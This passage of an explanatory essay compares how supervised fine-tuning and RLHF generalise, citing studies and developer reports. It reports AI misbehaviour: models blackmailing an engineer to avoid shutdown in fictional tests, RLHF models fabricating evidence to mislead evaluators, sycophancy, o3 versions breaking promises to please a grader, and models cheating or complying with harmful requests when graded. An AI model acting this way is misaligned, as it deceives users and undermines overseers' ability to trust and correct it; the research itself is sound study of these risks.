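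The researchers generated the reasoning with Qwen3-8B after training it on each task with reinforcement learning. They sampled 16 answers per problem and kept the correct ones. SFT therefore caught up by copying a model that had already learned the task through reinforcement learning.

### Longer training, better solutions and larger models

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reproduced Huan and colleagues' result and then trained for longer. They trained on about 20,000 mathematics problems with long reasoning written by Qwen3-32B. After one pass through the data, Qwen3-14B-Base had improved greatly in mathematics but little elsewhere, and had become worse at following instructions. Over eight passes, its scores in other subjects typically fell, recovered and then rose above those of the base model, so stopping early would have suggested that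 SFT on mathematics doesn't transfer to other subjects.

As accuracy fell early in training, the model wrote very long answers and often pursued unproductive ideas. Its answers grew shorter as accuracy recovered. Ren and colleagues take this as a sign that the model copies the surface features of long reasoning before it learns to use such reasoning.

The first three SFT rows below all took 640 training steps, although the third processed eight times as many examples per step.

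| Training data | Competition mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 14.7% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| 20,000 examples, one pass | 48.0% | 45.4% | 46.8% | 59.8% |
| 2,500 examples, eight passes | 61.7% | 51.7% | 59.9% | 63.4% |
| 20,000 examples, eight passes | 66.0% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same final solutions without the reasoning | 17.0% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
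| Human-written solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

The last row matters for the case against demonstrations. The human solutions were short and often skipped steps, and SFT on them made the model worse in every column. SFT on tidy solutions to the same problems, also without long reasoning, improved all four scores. An experiment that used only the human solutions would have made SFT look incapable of transfer. OpenAI's 2020 experiment had a similar limitation, because it compared RLHF with imitation of casual Reddit summaries.

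LIMA, a 2023 project, also emphasised quality. It fine-tuned a LLaMA model on 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations without reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues take its lesson to be that SFT is a "format teacher", which shows a model how to present abilities it already has. Later work supports choosing demonstrations carefully, but a small set isn't always enough. In Ren and colleagues' experiment, training on 20,000 examples worked better than training on 2,500 for the same number of passes through the data.

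SFT, too, can generalise better in larger models. With identical data, the 14B Qwen3 model improved broadly and the 4B and 8B models improved less. The 1.7B model gained little or got worse, even in mathematics, and its answers stayed long.

The models became better at reasoning but less safe. Ren and colleagues gave them harmful requests before and after SFT on the mathematics data. Models trained on long reasoning complied much more often after training, while those trained on the same solutions without the reasoning changed far less. The long-reasoning models produced justifications for answering, such as that the request was for education, in 67% of their responses, compared with 31% after SFT without long reasoning and 6% in the base model. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as one, which would mean that the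 demonstrations generalised further than the developers wanted.

Ren and colleagues also compared SFT with GRPO, using the same problems and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, but results on general abilities were mixed. They don't claim that SFT is better overall, because total compute differed and GRPO is sensitive to its reward design. SFT also had a larger model's solutions to learn from, while GRPO had only the correct answers.

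### Giving SFT as many answers as reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually trains on many answers to each problem, while SFT trains on one. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, removed that difference. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its average score on twelve tests in subjects such as science, planning and common sense, which they call general reasoning. GRPO, with eight answers per problem and a verifiable reward, raised this average from 33.8 to 43.8.

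The correct answers for SFT came from Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model, and from the Qwen2.5-7B model that had just been trained with reinforcement learning. With one correct answer per problem, SFT matched reinforcement learning in mathematics but not in general reasoning. The best result, 40.1, came from a mixture with 70% of the answers from the reinforcement-learning model.

They then increased the number of answers used for SFT. Training on about 39,600 correct answers, as many as GRPO had produced, brought SFT close to reinforcement learning. To match GRPO's total of 138,264 answers, they added 98,641 that ended in a wrong result.

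| Source of the demonstrations | One correct answer per problem | 138,264 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| The reinforcement-learning model | 38.7 | 43.7 |
| 90% reinforcement-learning model, 10% Qwen3-14B | 38.7 | 44.4 |

SFT on the reinforcement-learning model's answers thus tied with reinforcement learning, and the 90/10 mixture scored 0.6 points higher. That lead is about one standard error, which doesn't include variation between training runs because the researchers ran each only once. When they started from Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was 50/50 and scored 42.6, against 42.5 for reinforcement learning. In both cases, it is safer to say that the best mixture did as well as reinforcement learning than that it did better.

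Wrong answers can help in SFT because a model learns mostly from the steps in long solutions, and an error near the end affects little of the text. When Hou, Zhang and colleagues had two larger models check samples of the wrong answers, the models judged the intermediate steps correct, or mostly correct, in 82% to 91% of cases. Replacing about 10,000 of the wrong answers with new correct ones made no real difference, with a score of 43.4 instead of 43.7.

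A further test used fewer different answers and repeated them to keep the amount of computation roughly fixed. General reasoning got worse, but Ren and colleagues had found that repeating a small set worked better than one pass through a large one. Differences between the two sets of demonstrations may explain the conflict. Ren and colleagues used a larger model's long reasoning, which a base model may need several passes to absorb. In the other experiment, the answers came largely from a close relative of the model being trained, so that model could probably learn their style quickly and benefit more from new content.

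Hou, Zhang and colleagues attribute the benefit of more answers per problem to rarely used solution methods. They had a model label the methods in each answer and found 138, most of them uncommon. Going from one answer per problem to eight raised the number of methods in the data from 101 to 132. When they removed the rarest methods from the demonstrations, the resulting model used them less on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, and their appearances in correct answers fell from 108 to 40. This shows that SFT can pass on uncommon methods, but it doesn't show how much of the overall gain comes from them.

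A proof about a one-layer transformer supports the idea. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each linked to a different clue, and one answer dominates the demonstrations. In the test, only one clue appears. SFT makes very few errors when that clue's answer makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the demonstrations, but is right at most half the time when it makes up $1/K$ or less. With $K = 100$, these thresholds are 22% and 1%. Reinforcement learning succeeds for every clue.

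However, the proof makes reinforcement learning's task easy by assuming that the model already links every clue to its answer and that training uses the exact average reward, so correct answers can't be missed because they are rarely sampled. The theorem also depends on each method's share of the data, which collecting more answers from the same source doesn't raise on average. It therefore explains the benefit of balanced demonstrations better than the benefit of more demonstrations.

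The general-reasoning average also calls for caution, because part of reinforcement learning's 10-point gain may come from learning to finish an answer properly rather than from transferred reasoning. Three of the twelve tests supplied about 80% of the gain. MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, contributed the most. Reinforcement learning raised the base model's score on it from 9.2%, about what guessing would give, to 45.7%. SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem lowered the base model's score to 1.1%, far below guessing. As with HaluEval, scores that low suggest that many answers were in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

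### What the source of the data concedes

These results undermine the claim that SFT can only memorise, since the same loss function produced poor transfer with some demonstrations and good transfer with others. But they don't show that a developer can skip reinforcement learning, because the demonstrations that closed the gap came mostly from models trained with it. With 138,264 answers from Qwen3-14B alone, SFT on Qwen2.5-7B stayed 7 points behind.

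Adding data also helped much more when the answers came from the reinforcement-learning model. Going from one answer per problem to the full set added 5.0 points with that model's answers and 1.8 with Qwen3-14B's. Qwen3-14B is the stronger model, so the advantage can't come simply from better mathematics. Hou, Zhang and colleagues suggest that the reinforcement-learning model's answers suited the model being fine-tuned because they came from a version of itself, which fits the finding that staying close to the starting model reduces forgetting.

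Reinforcement learning may also benefit from concentrating on problems of middling difficulty. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem when all its sampled answers get the same score. With eight answers, a problem that the model solves half the time produces both right and wrong answers 99% of the time, while one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time does so only 8% of the time. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, attributes reinforcement learning's advantage to its data and narrows the gap by filtering the demonstrations for SFT. Similarly, Hou, Zhang and colleagues found that general reasoning improved when they dropped the problems that their model never solved during reinforcement learning, which reduced the demonstrations from 15,000 to about 10,000.

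A developer can apply such a filter without reinforcement learning by sampling from the starting model and checking the answers. Chen and colleagues found that SFT on the model's own correct answers worked well when they generated new answers before each pass. This repeated sampling and scoring removes much of the simplicity that makes SFT attractive. The method also needs a reliable way to tell good answers from bad ones, which for open-ended requests again means people or a reward model.

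### Supervised alignment training in production models

Most of the experiments above used models of 7 to 14 billion parameters and problems with right answers. Anthropic has studied supervised training meant to make its own Claude models behave well. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) starts from tests in which models faced fictional ethical dilemmas and sometimes behaved very badly, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

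Training a model on dilemmas similar to those in the test improved its scores there, but not its results in separate audits of its behaviour. Training it to advise people on their own ethical dilemmas transferred much further and reduced its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing the choice oneself. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AI systems behaving well.

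The successful methods were supervised. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of May and June*, a research digest, describes them as fine-tuning on synthetic documents and supervised learning on high-quality examples. Supervised training can therefore change how a production model behaves in situations far from its training data. The work compared kinds of supervised data but didn't compare SFT with RLHF, so it doesn't show which of those two methods would have transferred further. Its results do follow the same pattern as the card game, where demonstrations that included reasons taught something broader than the narrow habit learned from demonstrations that looked like the test.

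What a model learns from demonstrations also depends on its earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of the models' intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on demonstrations. Two models with identical fine-tuning could learn different values, depending on which specification the documents discussed, because the demonstrations were compatible with more than one set of values.

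OpenAI had less success with a related method. *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about misaligned AI made its behaviour worse in situations similar to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after later training in reasoning, and it didn't carry over to more realistic tests of chat and agent behaviour. On those tests, models trained on documents about well-behaved AI scored about the same as models trained on documents about misaligned AI. The researchers describe these as early negative results and still hope that other versions of the method will generalise better.

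## Can RLHF generalise the wrong lesson?

Scores, like demonstrations, can be compatible with more than one set of values. A policy can earn high scores from a reward model by learning to give accurate, useful answers or by learning to please whoever is judging. The two lessons lead to the same answer unless the judge is wrong, for example when a user asks about a business plan they are proud of that has a fatal flaw.

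The possibility that RLHF teaches a policy to please labellers weakens some of the evidence that it generalises well. Win rates on unfamiliar inputs reflect another judge's preferences. If that judge shares the labellers' tastes, a policy that has learned to please them will keep winning on new topics.

### How a slight bias becomes a habit

Sycophancy is the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with a mistaken belief. Suppose that labellers choose an answer that agrees with a user's mistake over one that corrects it 55% of the time. An accurate reward model then scores agreement 0.2 points higher. If the SFT model agrees with 20% of such mistakes, the formula for the RLHF optimum gives these results:

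| Weight of the KL penalty ($\beta$) | Odds of agreeing multiplied by | Mistakes the model agrees with |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model, before RLHF | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |

At 0.05, the value Kirk and colleagues used, a nearly even split among labellers produces a model that almost always agrees. SFT would copy the demonstrators' rate of agreement without amplifying it, at least if the model samples its answers. A real RLHF run may amplify agreement less than the table shows, but the effect is in the same direction.

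Labellers don't even have to like agreement for its own sake. Let $s$ be 1 for an answer that agrees and 0 for one that doesn't. As $\beta$ falls and the optimum moves away from the SFT model, the average of $s$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[s]}{d(1/\beta)} = \text{Cov}(r, s),$$

where the covariance is positive if answers that agree tend to score higher. Any trait that accompanies high scores therefore becomes more common. If friendly answers are usually both better explained and more agreeable, rewarding good explanations will also spread agreement.

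Biologists use a similar formula, the Price equation, to describe how traits spread through a population. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applied it to features inside a language model during 20 steps of GRPO on grade-school maths problems. The experiment kept each answer's features fixed, so a feature could become more common only if training favoured the answers that contained it. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with whether it became more or less common, although the size and course of the change varied. The rewards were verifiable and didn't come from human ratings, so the result supports the general mechanism but isn't evidence about people's biases.

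A habit of agreeing with users can spread across topics because the same parameters produce every answer. A reward for explaining tax law well mostly teaches the model about tax law, but agreeing can earn a reward in conversations about tax, poetry or medicine, so training reinforces it far more often.

### Sycophancy in preference data and in ChatGPT

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Sharma, Tong and colleagues looked for this bias in Anthropic's human preference data. They labelled pairs of answers with features such as truthfulness and estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people chose. They also tested the reward model used for Claude 2 on conversations in which the user stated a misconception. It scored an answer endorsing the misconception above a brief correction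 95% of the time. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, the model still scored the endorsement higher almost half the time on the hardest misconceptions.

The problem appeared in ChatGPT after OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model, on 25 April 2025. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

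The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. These ratings are human feedback, but they come from ordinary users rather than trained labellers comparing two answers. Since OpenAI changed several things at once, it's unclear how much the ratings contributed.

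OpenAI's usual measures of quality did not reveal the problem either. The new version did well in automatic tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check specifically for sycophancy and released the model.

### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to notice. They fine-tuned a 7B model with SFT and then with PPO for each of two tasks. The first task was to answer a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for the choice. The second was to write a program.

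For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of answers and arguments from this task and the other on human judgements from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. The programming reward only imitated human judgement. The researchers had noticed that people usually check programs with a few simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem.

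They then paid 35 experienced readers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the outputs, without saying which model had produced them. The last two columns below show how often these evaluators accepted wrong outputs on problems that both models got wrong.

| Task and reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted after SFT | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
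| Questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward model, evaluators misjudged 58.5% of all answers after RLHF, up from 42.9%, which is worse than random guessing. Lack of effort doesn't explain the change, because evaluators used their full three minutes on questions answered by either model and spent slightly longer on the RLHF model's programs.

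The SFT model also made up evidence for its wrong answers, but this evidence was sometimes nonsensical, and its arguments could start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other. The RLHF model's arguments were more consistent, and its made-up evidence, which included statistics, was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though these tests were not used in training.

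Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding outputs that were actually correct. These models became more accurate, and their mistakes misled people far less often. Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to cause the problem, which depended on a reward with the same weaknesses as people's judgement.

The evaluators had only three minutes to read 5,000 tokens, which few people can do, so most had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Evaluators with more time might have resisted it better, but developers also use feedback from people who judge quickly. The experiment shows that a persuasive habit learned from a reward model can also work on new human judges. It did not test whether the habit spreads to new topics.

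### Siding with the grader

A model could also learn a more general lesson than "agree with the user", such as "find out what the grader rewards and do that". Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this reward-seeking. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, they looked for it in four versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, taken from successive stages of one reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

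*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of the work, gives an example in which a late version of the model was asked for a random odd number. A stray block of data in the prompt suggested that a grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4. But a capable model may recognise such a clue as a test and behave differently. The researchers therefore used further training to change what the models believed.

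They made two copies of each version. One copy trained on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents according to which OpenAI's grader preferred one style of code and another party preferred the opposite. The second copy's documents reversed the preferences. The other party was OpenAI's leadership, users or, as a control, EU law. For a style $f$, the measure is

$$\text{gap} = P(f \mid \text{grader wants } f,\ \text{other party doesn't}) - P(f \mid \text{other party wants } f,\ \text{grader doesn't}).$$

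The gap is zero for a model that ignores both parties and 100 points for one that always follows the grader. Naming two parties with opposite wishes matters because otherwise a helpful model might infer that users want whatever the grader wants.

The gap in the grader's favour, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the early versions to the late ones. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, the gap between the two sides changed much less. The growth was clear on short Python problems but smaller and less certain on some other tests, including realistic programming exercises.

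The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership supposedly wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded. The late version's honesty therefore depended largely on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A test involving falsified reports showed a similar pattern.

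These results don't directly concern human feedback, because Højmark and colleagues describe the grader as an automated process and their documents portrayed one that used verifiable rewards. Reward models trained on human comparisons are graders too, and the researchers suggest that a model trained with RLHF might be most sensitive to what is rewarded in ordinary conversation. They measured only coding and related tasks, so this is a conjecture. The results also come from a single training run, and the added documents may have changed the models in unintended ways.

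### Why varied training might make it worse

Long Ouyang suspected that InstructGPT generalised well because its training prompts were so varied. The same variety could also reinforce a habit of pleasing the grader. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) sets out a mathematical framework for why traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, including reward-seeking, in which the model tries to do whatever the grader will score highly.

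Suppose a developer has 10,000 training problems, divided evenly among different kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind applies to 1,000 problems if there are 10 kinds, but to only 10 problems if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader wants can help with all 10,000 in either case. So can reading instructions carefully or checking one's work, so the same reasoning also helps explain why varied training teaches useful general skills. It applies to reinforcement learning in general, whatever the source of the reward.

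The model's tendencies before training also matter. Redwood Research argues that a pattern of thought becomes likely after training if it leads to behaviour that training selects and was reasonably likely to begin with. *Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model of reward-seeking, found that enough variety could make up for a low starting probability. Each tenfold drop in starting probability required multiplying the variety by a roughly constant factor.

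One experiment suggests that bad behaviour learned in training can be limited to situations where the model expects to be graded. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 experiment in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst automatically graded tasks they could find. The model learned to cheat on many other graded tasks. On requests unrelated to grading, such as a user asking for help with a terrorist plot, it behaved no worse than the ordinary model. But it complied with such requests when the prompt said it would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

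Automatically graded tasks often look different from ordinary conversations, so a model can learn to treat the two differently. If the model learns the wrong lesson from the graded tasks, that separation can protect users. The protection might be weaker after RLHF, because RLHF prompts often come from real users and the model has less to distinguish training from use.

### Would SFT avoid the problem?

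SFT can teach a model to please people even though no grader scores its answers during training. In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), Perez, Ringer and colleagues gave models a user's biography followed by a question on which the user probably had a view. Anthropic's 52B models matched the user's view on more than 90% of questions about philosophy and language research. They did so about as often before any RLHF as after it, so the base model had already learned to do this from its training text.

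Ordinary instruction tuning can strengthen sycophancy. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023) found in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* that SFT on a large collection of academic tasks made Google's PaLM models repeat users' opinions more often. They reduced this tendency with further SFT on examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion.

SFT can even produce something close to reward-seeking. To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues used SFT to train versions of an open 120B model to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The training examples were office-like tasks, but the version trained to please the grader also followed the grader's supposed preferences when writing short Python programs, favouring them over users' preferences by 81 points. The researchers had deliberately selected examples of this behaviour,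 whereas reinforcement learning can find it without demonstrations.

Better reward models help with some errors. Gao and colleagues found that a policy can be trained further against a larger reward model before it starts to exploit the model's mistakes. New comparisons of the current policy's answers can also expose a trick that the old data didn't cover, if labellers notice it. But if labellers choose agreement 55% of the time, a larger reward model with more data will only learn that preference more accurately. Correcting it requires better judgements, for example from people who have time to check the facts.

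The o3 results also come from a run without safety training, whereas released models go through further training. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports a test by the security company Gray Swan of how often models cheat to pass a check. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated 0.8% of the time and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 4.1%, while models from several other developers cheated more than 10% of the time. A low rate doesn't show why a model behaved well. In an example from Højmark and colleagues, GPT-5.5 faced a choice between a grader's preferences and a user's, recognised it as a test, and then followed the user's.

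Good traits learned through reinforcement learning can also generalise. The Decoder reports that, for its "beneficial trait" training, OpenAI added a small number of realistic conversations testing traits such as truthfulness to its usual reinforcement learning. The model improved on 44 of 53 benchmarks, including tests of sycophancy, deception and reward hacking. Training on health conversations alone also improved results on tests unrelated to health. However, these benchmarks also have graders, so the model could have improved on some of them by getting better at recognising what the graders reward.

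## What do developers do now, and what reasons do they give?

Despite these risks, developers still train their models further after SFT. InstructGPT relied on human comparisons for this training, but recent models learn from a mixture of automatic checks, AI judges, written principles and some human judgement.

### Why Meta stopped collecting demonstrations

Meta gave unusually explicit reasons for preferring RLHF when it released Llama 2, a family of open models with up to 70B parameters. Many of its researchers at first preferred demonstrations, which give feedback on every token, and saw reinforcement learning as unstable. But they concluded in *Llama 2* (2023) that reinforcement learning had "proved highly effective, particularly given its cost and time effectiveness".

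Meta stopped collecting demonstrations after 27,540. Its researchers had checked 180 examples by hand and found that the SFT model's answers were often as good as the ones annotators wrote. They therefore had annotators compare answers instead, and eventually collected about 1.4 million comparisons. For each one, an annotator wrote a prompt, chose between answers from two versions of the model, and marked how much better the chosen answer was.

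The researchers also argued that annotators vary more in how well they write answers than in how they judge them. An SFT model learns to imitate all of their writing, including the worst. If 5% of the demonstrations are poor, the model will write poor answers about 5% of the time. If a reward model scores those answers 3 points below the rest and $\beta$ is 1, the RLHF optimum cuts their share to 0.3%. But a developer could also use the reward model's scores to filter the demonstrations before SFT.

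Much of Llama 2's RLHF was a form of SFT. Until the fourth of five rounds, Meta used only rejection sampling, which is SFT on a model's own highest-scoring answers. Meta trained the smaller models on the 70B model's selected answers instead. It later added PPO on top of rejection sampling. One of the early rounds made the model worse at writing rhyming lines, and Meta dealt with such losses by adding the best answers from previous rounds to the training data.

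Meta used SFT, rejection sampling and DPO for Llama 3 (2024), a year after praising reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues point out that Meta described only DPO as its optimisation method for Llama 3, whereas it had explored PPO for Llama 2.

### What recent models are trained with

The fullest recent accounts come from developers who release their models' weights. They include *GLM-5* (2026), *Olmo 3* (2025) from the non-profit institute Ai2, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

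| Model | Date | Training after the base model | Source of feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat, up to 70B | 2023 | SFT, rejection sampling, PPO | Human comparisons |
| Llama 3, up to 405B | 2024 | SFT, rejection sampling, DPO | Human comparisons |
| GPT-4o update, size undisclosed | April 2025 | SFT, reinforcement learning | Several rewards, including users' ratings |
| Olmo 3.1 Think, 32B | December 2025 | SFT, DPO, reinforcement learning | Pairs of answers from a strong and a weak model, verifiable rewards, an AI judge |
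| GLM-5 | February 2026 | SFT, three stages of reinforcement learning, on-policy distillation | Verifiable rewards, reward models, AI judges |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1.6T | 2026 | SFT and reinforcement learning for each specialist model, then on-policy distillation | Verifiable rewards, an AI judge with written criteria |
| Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, size undisclosed | June 2026 | Undisclosed | Partly workers' choices between answers |

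Developers that describe their training stages all still use SFT. Ai2 uses it for its main Olmo 3 models, though it has also released research versions that go straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. In the *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026), the Korean company Upstage describes SFT as teaching the basic reasoning skills that reinforcement learning later combines. Upstage's SFT demonstrations include successful answers from preliminary reinforcement-learning runs.

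Some evidence supports this division of labour. The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes experiments on artificial reasoning tasks with correct answers. Reinforcement learning generalised to unfamiliar problems when it followed SFT on basic skills, but not when it followed SFT on complete solutions. The survey credits DeepSeek-R1 with making SFT plus reinforcement learning the dominant method for training reasoning models, and adds that researchers still don't fully understand what each stage contributes.

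Developers also differ on the order of the later stages. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists the published versions of several open models. OLMo 2 went through DPO and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, while Apertus 1.5, a Swiss model, went through reinforcement learning first, then DPO and a final alignment stage.

### How AI judges replaced many of the labellers

DeepSeek used to follow the usual division, with automatic checks for tasks that have right answers and RLHF for those that don't. For V4, it replaced reward models that output a single number with a language model that judges each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria for the task. The same network writes and judges the answers, and DeepSeek uses reinforcement learning to improve it at both. DeepSeek reports better results from this method with only a small, varied set of human annotations.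 A model that judges itself may overlook the mistakes it tends to make.

The GLM-5 developers combine three kinds of reward for general conversation because each has a different weakness. Fixed rules are precise but narrow. Reward models that output a number are efficient and give steady scores, but the policy can exploit them more easily. AI judges that write out an assessment are harder to exploit, but their scores vary more. Human preferences may still shape the reward models and AI judges, but people don't have to compare every new set of answers.

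Both projects end with on-policy distillation. GLM-5 uses it to recover skills lost during successive stages of reinforcement learning, with earlier versions of the model as teachers. DeepSeek first trains more than ten specialists, for fields such as mathematics and coding, and then trains one student to minimise

$$\sum_i w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}),$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is the $i$-th specialist and $w_i$ its weight. This replaced a stage in which the previous model had learned from a mixture of rewards.

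Written principles also have a larger role. In Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method from 2022, a model follows a list of principles to revise its own answers and rank alternatives. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behaviour matches the values in Claude's constitution. Anthropic also pays workers to choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. OpenAI's account of its sycophantic GPT-4o update describes SFT followed by rewards for qualities including correctness, safety, agreement with its written specification and pleasing users.

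The name *RLHF* is therefore too narrow for much of this training. *Graph Engineering in the Era of LLM Agents* (2026), another survey, describes modern pipelines as combining demonstrations, preferences, verifiable rewards and feedback from interacting with tools and environments.

### Are comparisons cheaper?

Meta called RLHF cheap and quick but gave no prices for its labels. Its figures allow a rough estimate. Answers in its comparisons averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words. Suppose an annotator reads 240 words a minute and composes 20. Reading two answers takes about a minute and a half, while writing one takes nearly nine minutes, so a comparison costs about a sixth as much as a demonstration. (This leaves out writing the prompt and reading the earlier conversation, which both tasks can involve.)

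But Meta collected about 50 times as many comparisons as demonstrations. At these speeds, the comparisons would have taken around 35,000 hours and the demonstrations around 4,000, so although each comparison was cheaper, the comparisons probably cost much more in total. Annotators could have written about 240,000 more demonstrations in those 35,000 hours, and Meta's results don't show what the extra demonstrations would have achieved.

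A demonstration also contains more information than a comparison. Choosing one of two answers and one of four strengths of preference gives eight possible labels, or at most three bits, while a 175-word answer shows the model hundreds of token choices. The stronger economic argument for comparisons is that a reward model trained on them can score any number of new answers without more human work. AI judges reduce human work further, so this argument explains the move away from human comparisons just as well as the earlier move away from demonstrations.

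### Other reasons developers give

Meta's claim that models outgrow their annotators has some support, though Meta's evidence was an informal check of 180 examples. If the SFT model already writes as well as the annotators, more of their writing may add little. But an annotator who is worse than the model on average can still write better answers to some prompts. Ai2 later found a clearer case with demonstrations from another AI model. After Olmo 3's main SFT stage, further SFT on reasoning written by Qwen3 32B made the model worse. Ai2 then paired Qwen3 32B's answers, as the preferred ones, with answers from a model of only 0.6B parameters, and DPO on these pairs improved Olmo 3.

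That result shows that a model can still learn from a comparison after copying the better answer has stopped helping. The training required no fresh samples from the model being trained and no human judgement, since Ai2 assumed that the larger model's answers were better, so the result supports learning from preferences but not RLHF in particular.

Meta also valued being able to collect new comparisons of answers from each version of the model, which it did every week to keep its reward models accurate. By the third round of RLHF, its models scored higher than ChatGPT on Meta's own reward models, and the final version won more than 60% of comparisons judged by GPT-4. But each round also had more data and a better reward model, so these results don't isolate the benefit of fresh answers. The need for fresh comparisons is also partly a drawback of RLHF, since a good demonstration remains a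 good answer after the model has changed.

Another reason is that people can easily judge some qualities that they would struggle to define. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes RLHF as useful for intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate". Examples include tone and whether a refusal is justified. Meta's annotators agreed closely when judging Llama 2-Chat's answers for safety violations, averaging 0.92 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement. They agreed less about helpfulness, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55, although they used a different rating scale for those judgments.

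People can judge safety easily, but demonstrations can also teach it. In one experiment, Meta used supervised fine-tuning to train the Llama 2 base model on increasing amounts of safety data. The model's answers to risky prompts became much safer, while its helpfulness scores stayed about the same. It also refused more harmless requests that sounded dangerous.

GLM-5's developers have returned to using demonstrations to teach tone. They found that training on model-written answers alone tends to produce wordy, formulaic prose, so they added answers by expert human writers as examples of style and quality during general reinforcement learning. An AI judge trained on formulaic prose may fail to identify good prose, even if people find it easier to recognise than to write.

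### What developers publish about generalisation

Developers offer less evidence for generalisation than for the practical reasons. The most striking example in Meta's Llama 2 report came from SFT. Researchers added 1,000 demonstrations that answered questions about dates, such as how long ago Barack Obama became president, and attached the date of each question. In dozens of manual tests, the model then handled new questions about time sensibly. Llama 2-Chat also used tools such as a calculator without demonstrations of tool use, but it had been through both SFT and RLHF, so either could have been responsible.

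*ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives a more recent example. GLM 4.6, a model with 355 billion parameters, was trained on simulated customer-support work, with rewards based on rubrics written by experts. After one pass through the data, its scores rose by 11.4 points on new tasks of the same kind, 4.5 on a test of calling software functions, 7.4 on another customer-service test and 6.8 on long tasks such as managing servers and synchronising databases.

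The model improved on unfamiliar tasks, and it is far larger than the models in most controlled studies. But it was compared only with itself before the extra training. SFT on good solutions to the customer-support tasks might have transferred just as well, or it might have damaged the model's other skills, as SFT did in several of the experiments with verifiable rewards.

### What each stage added to Olmo 3

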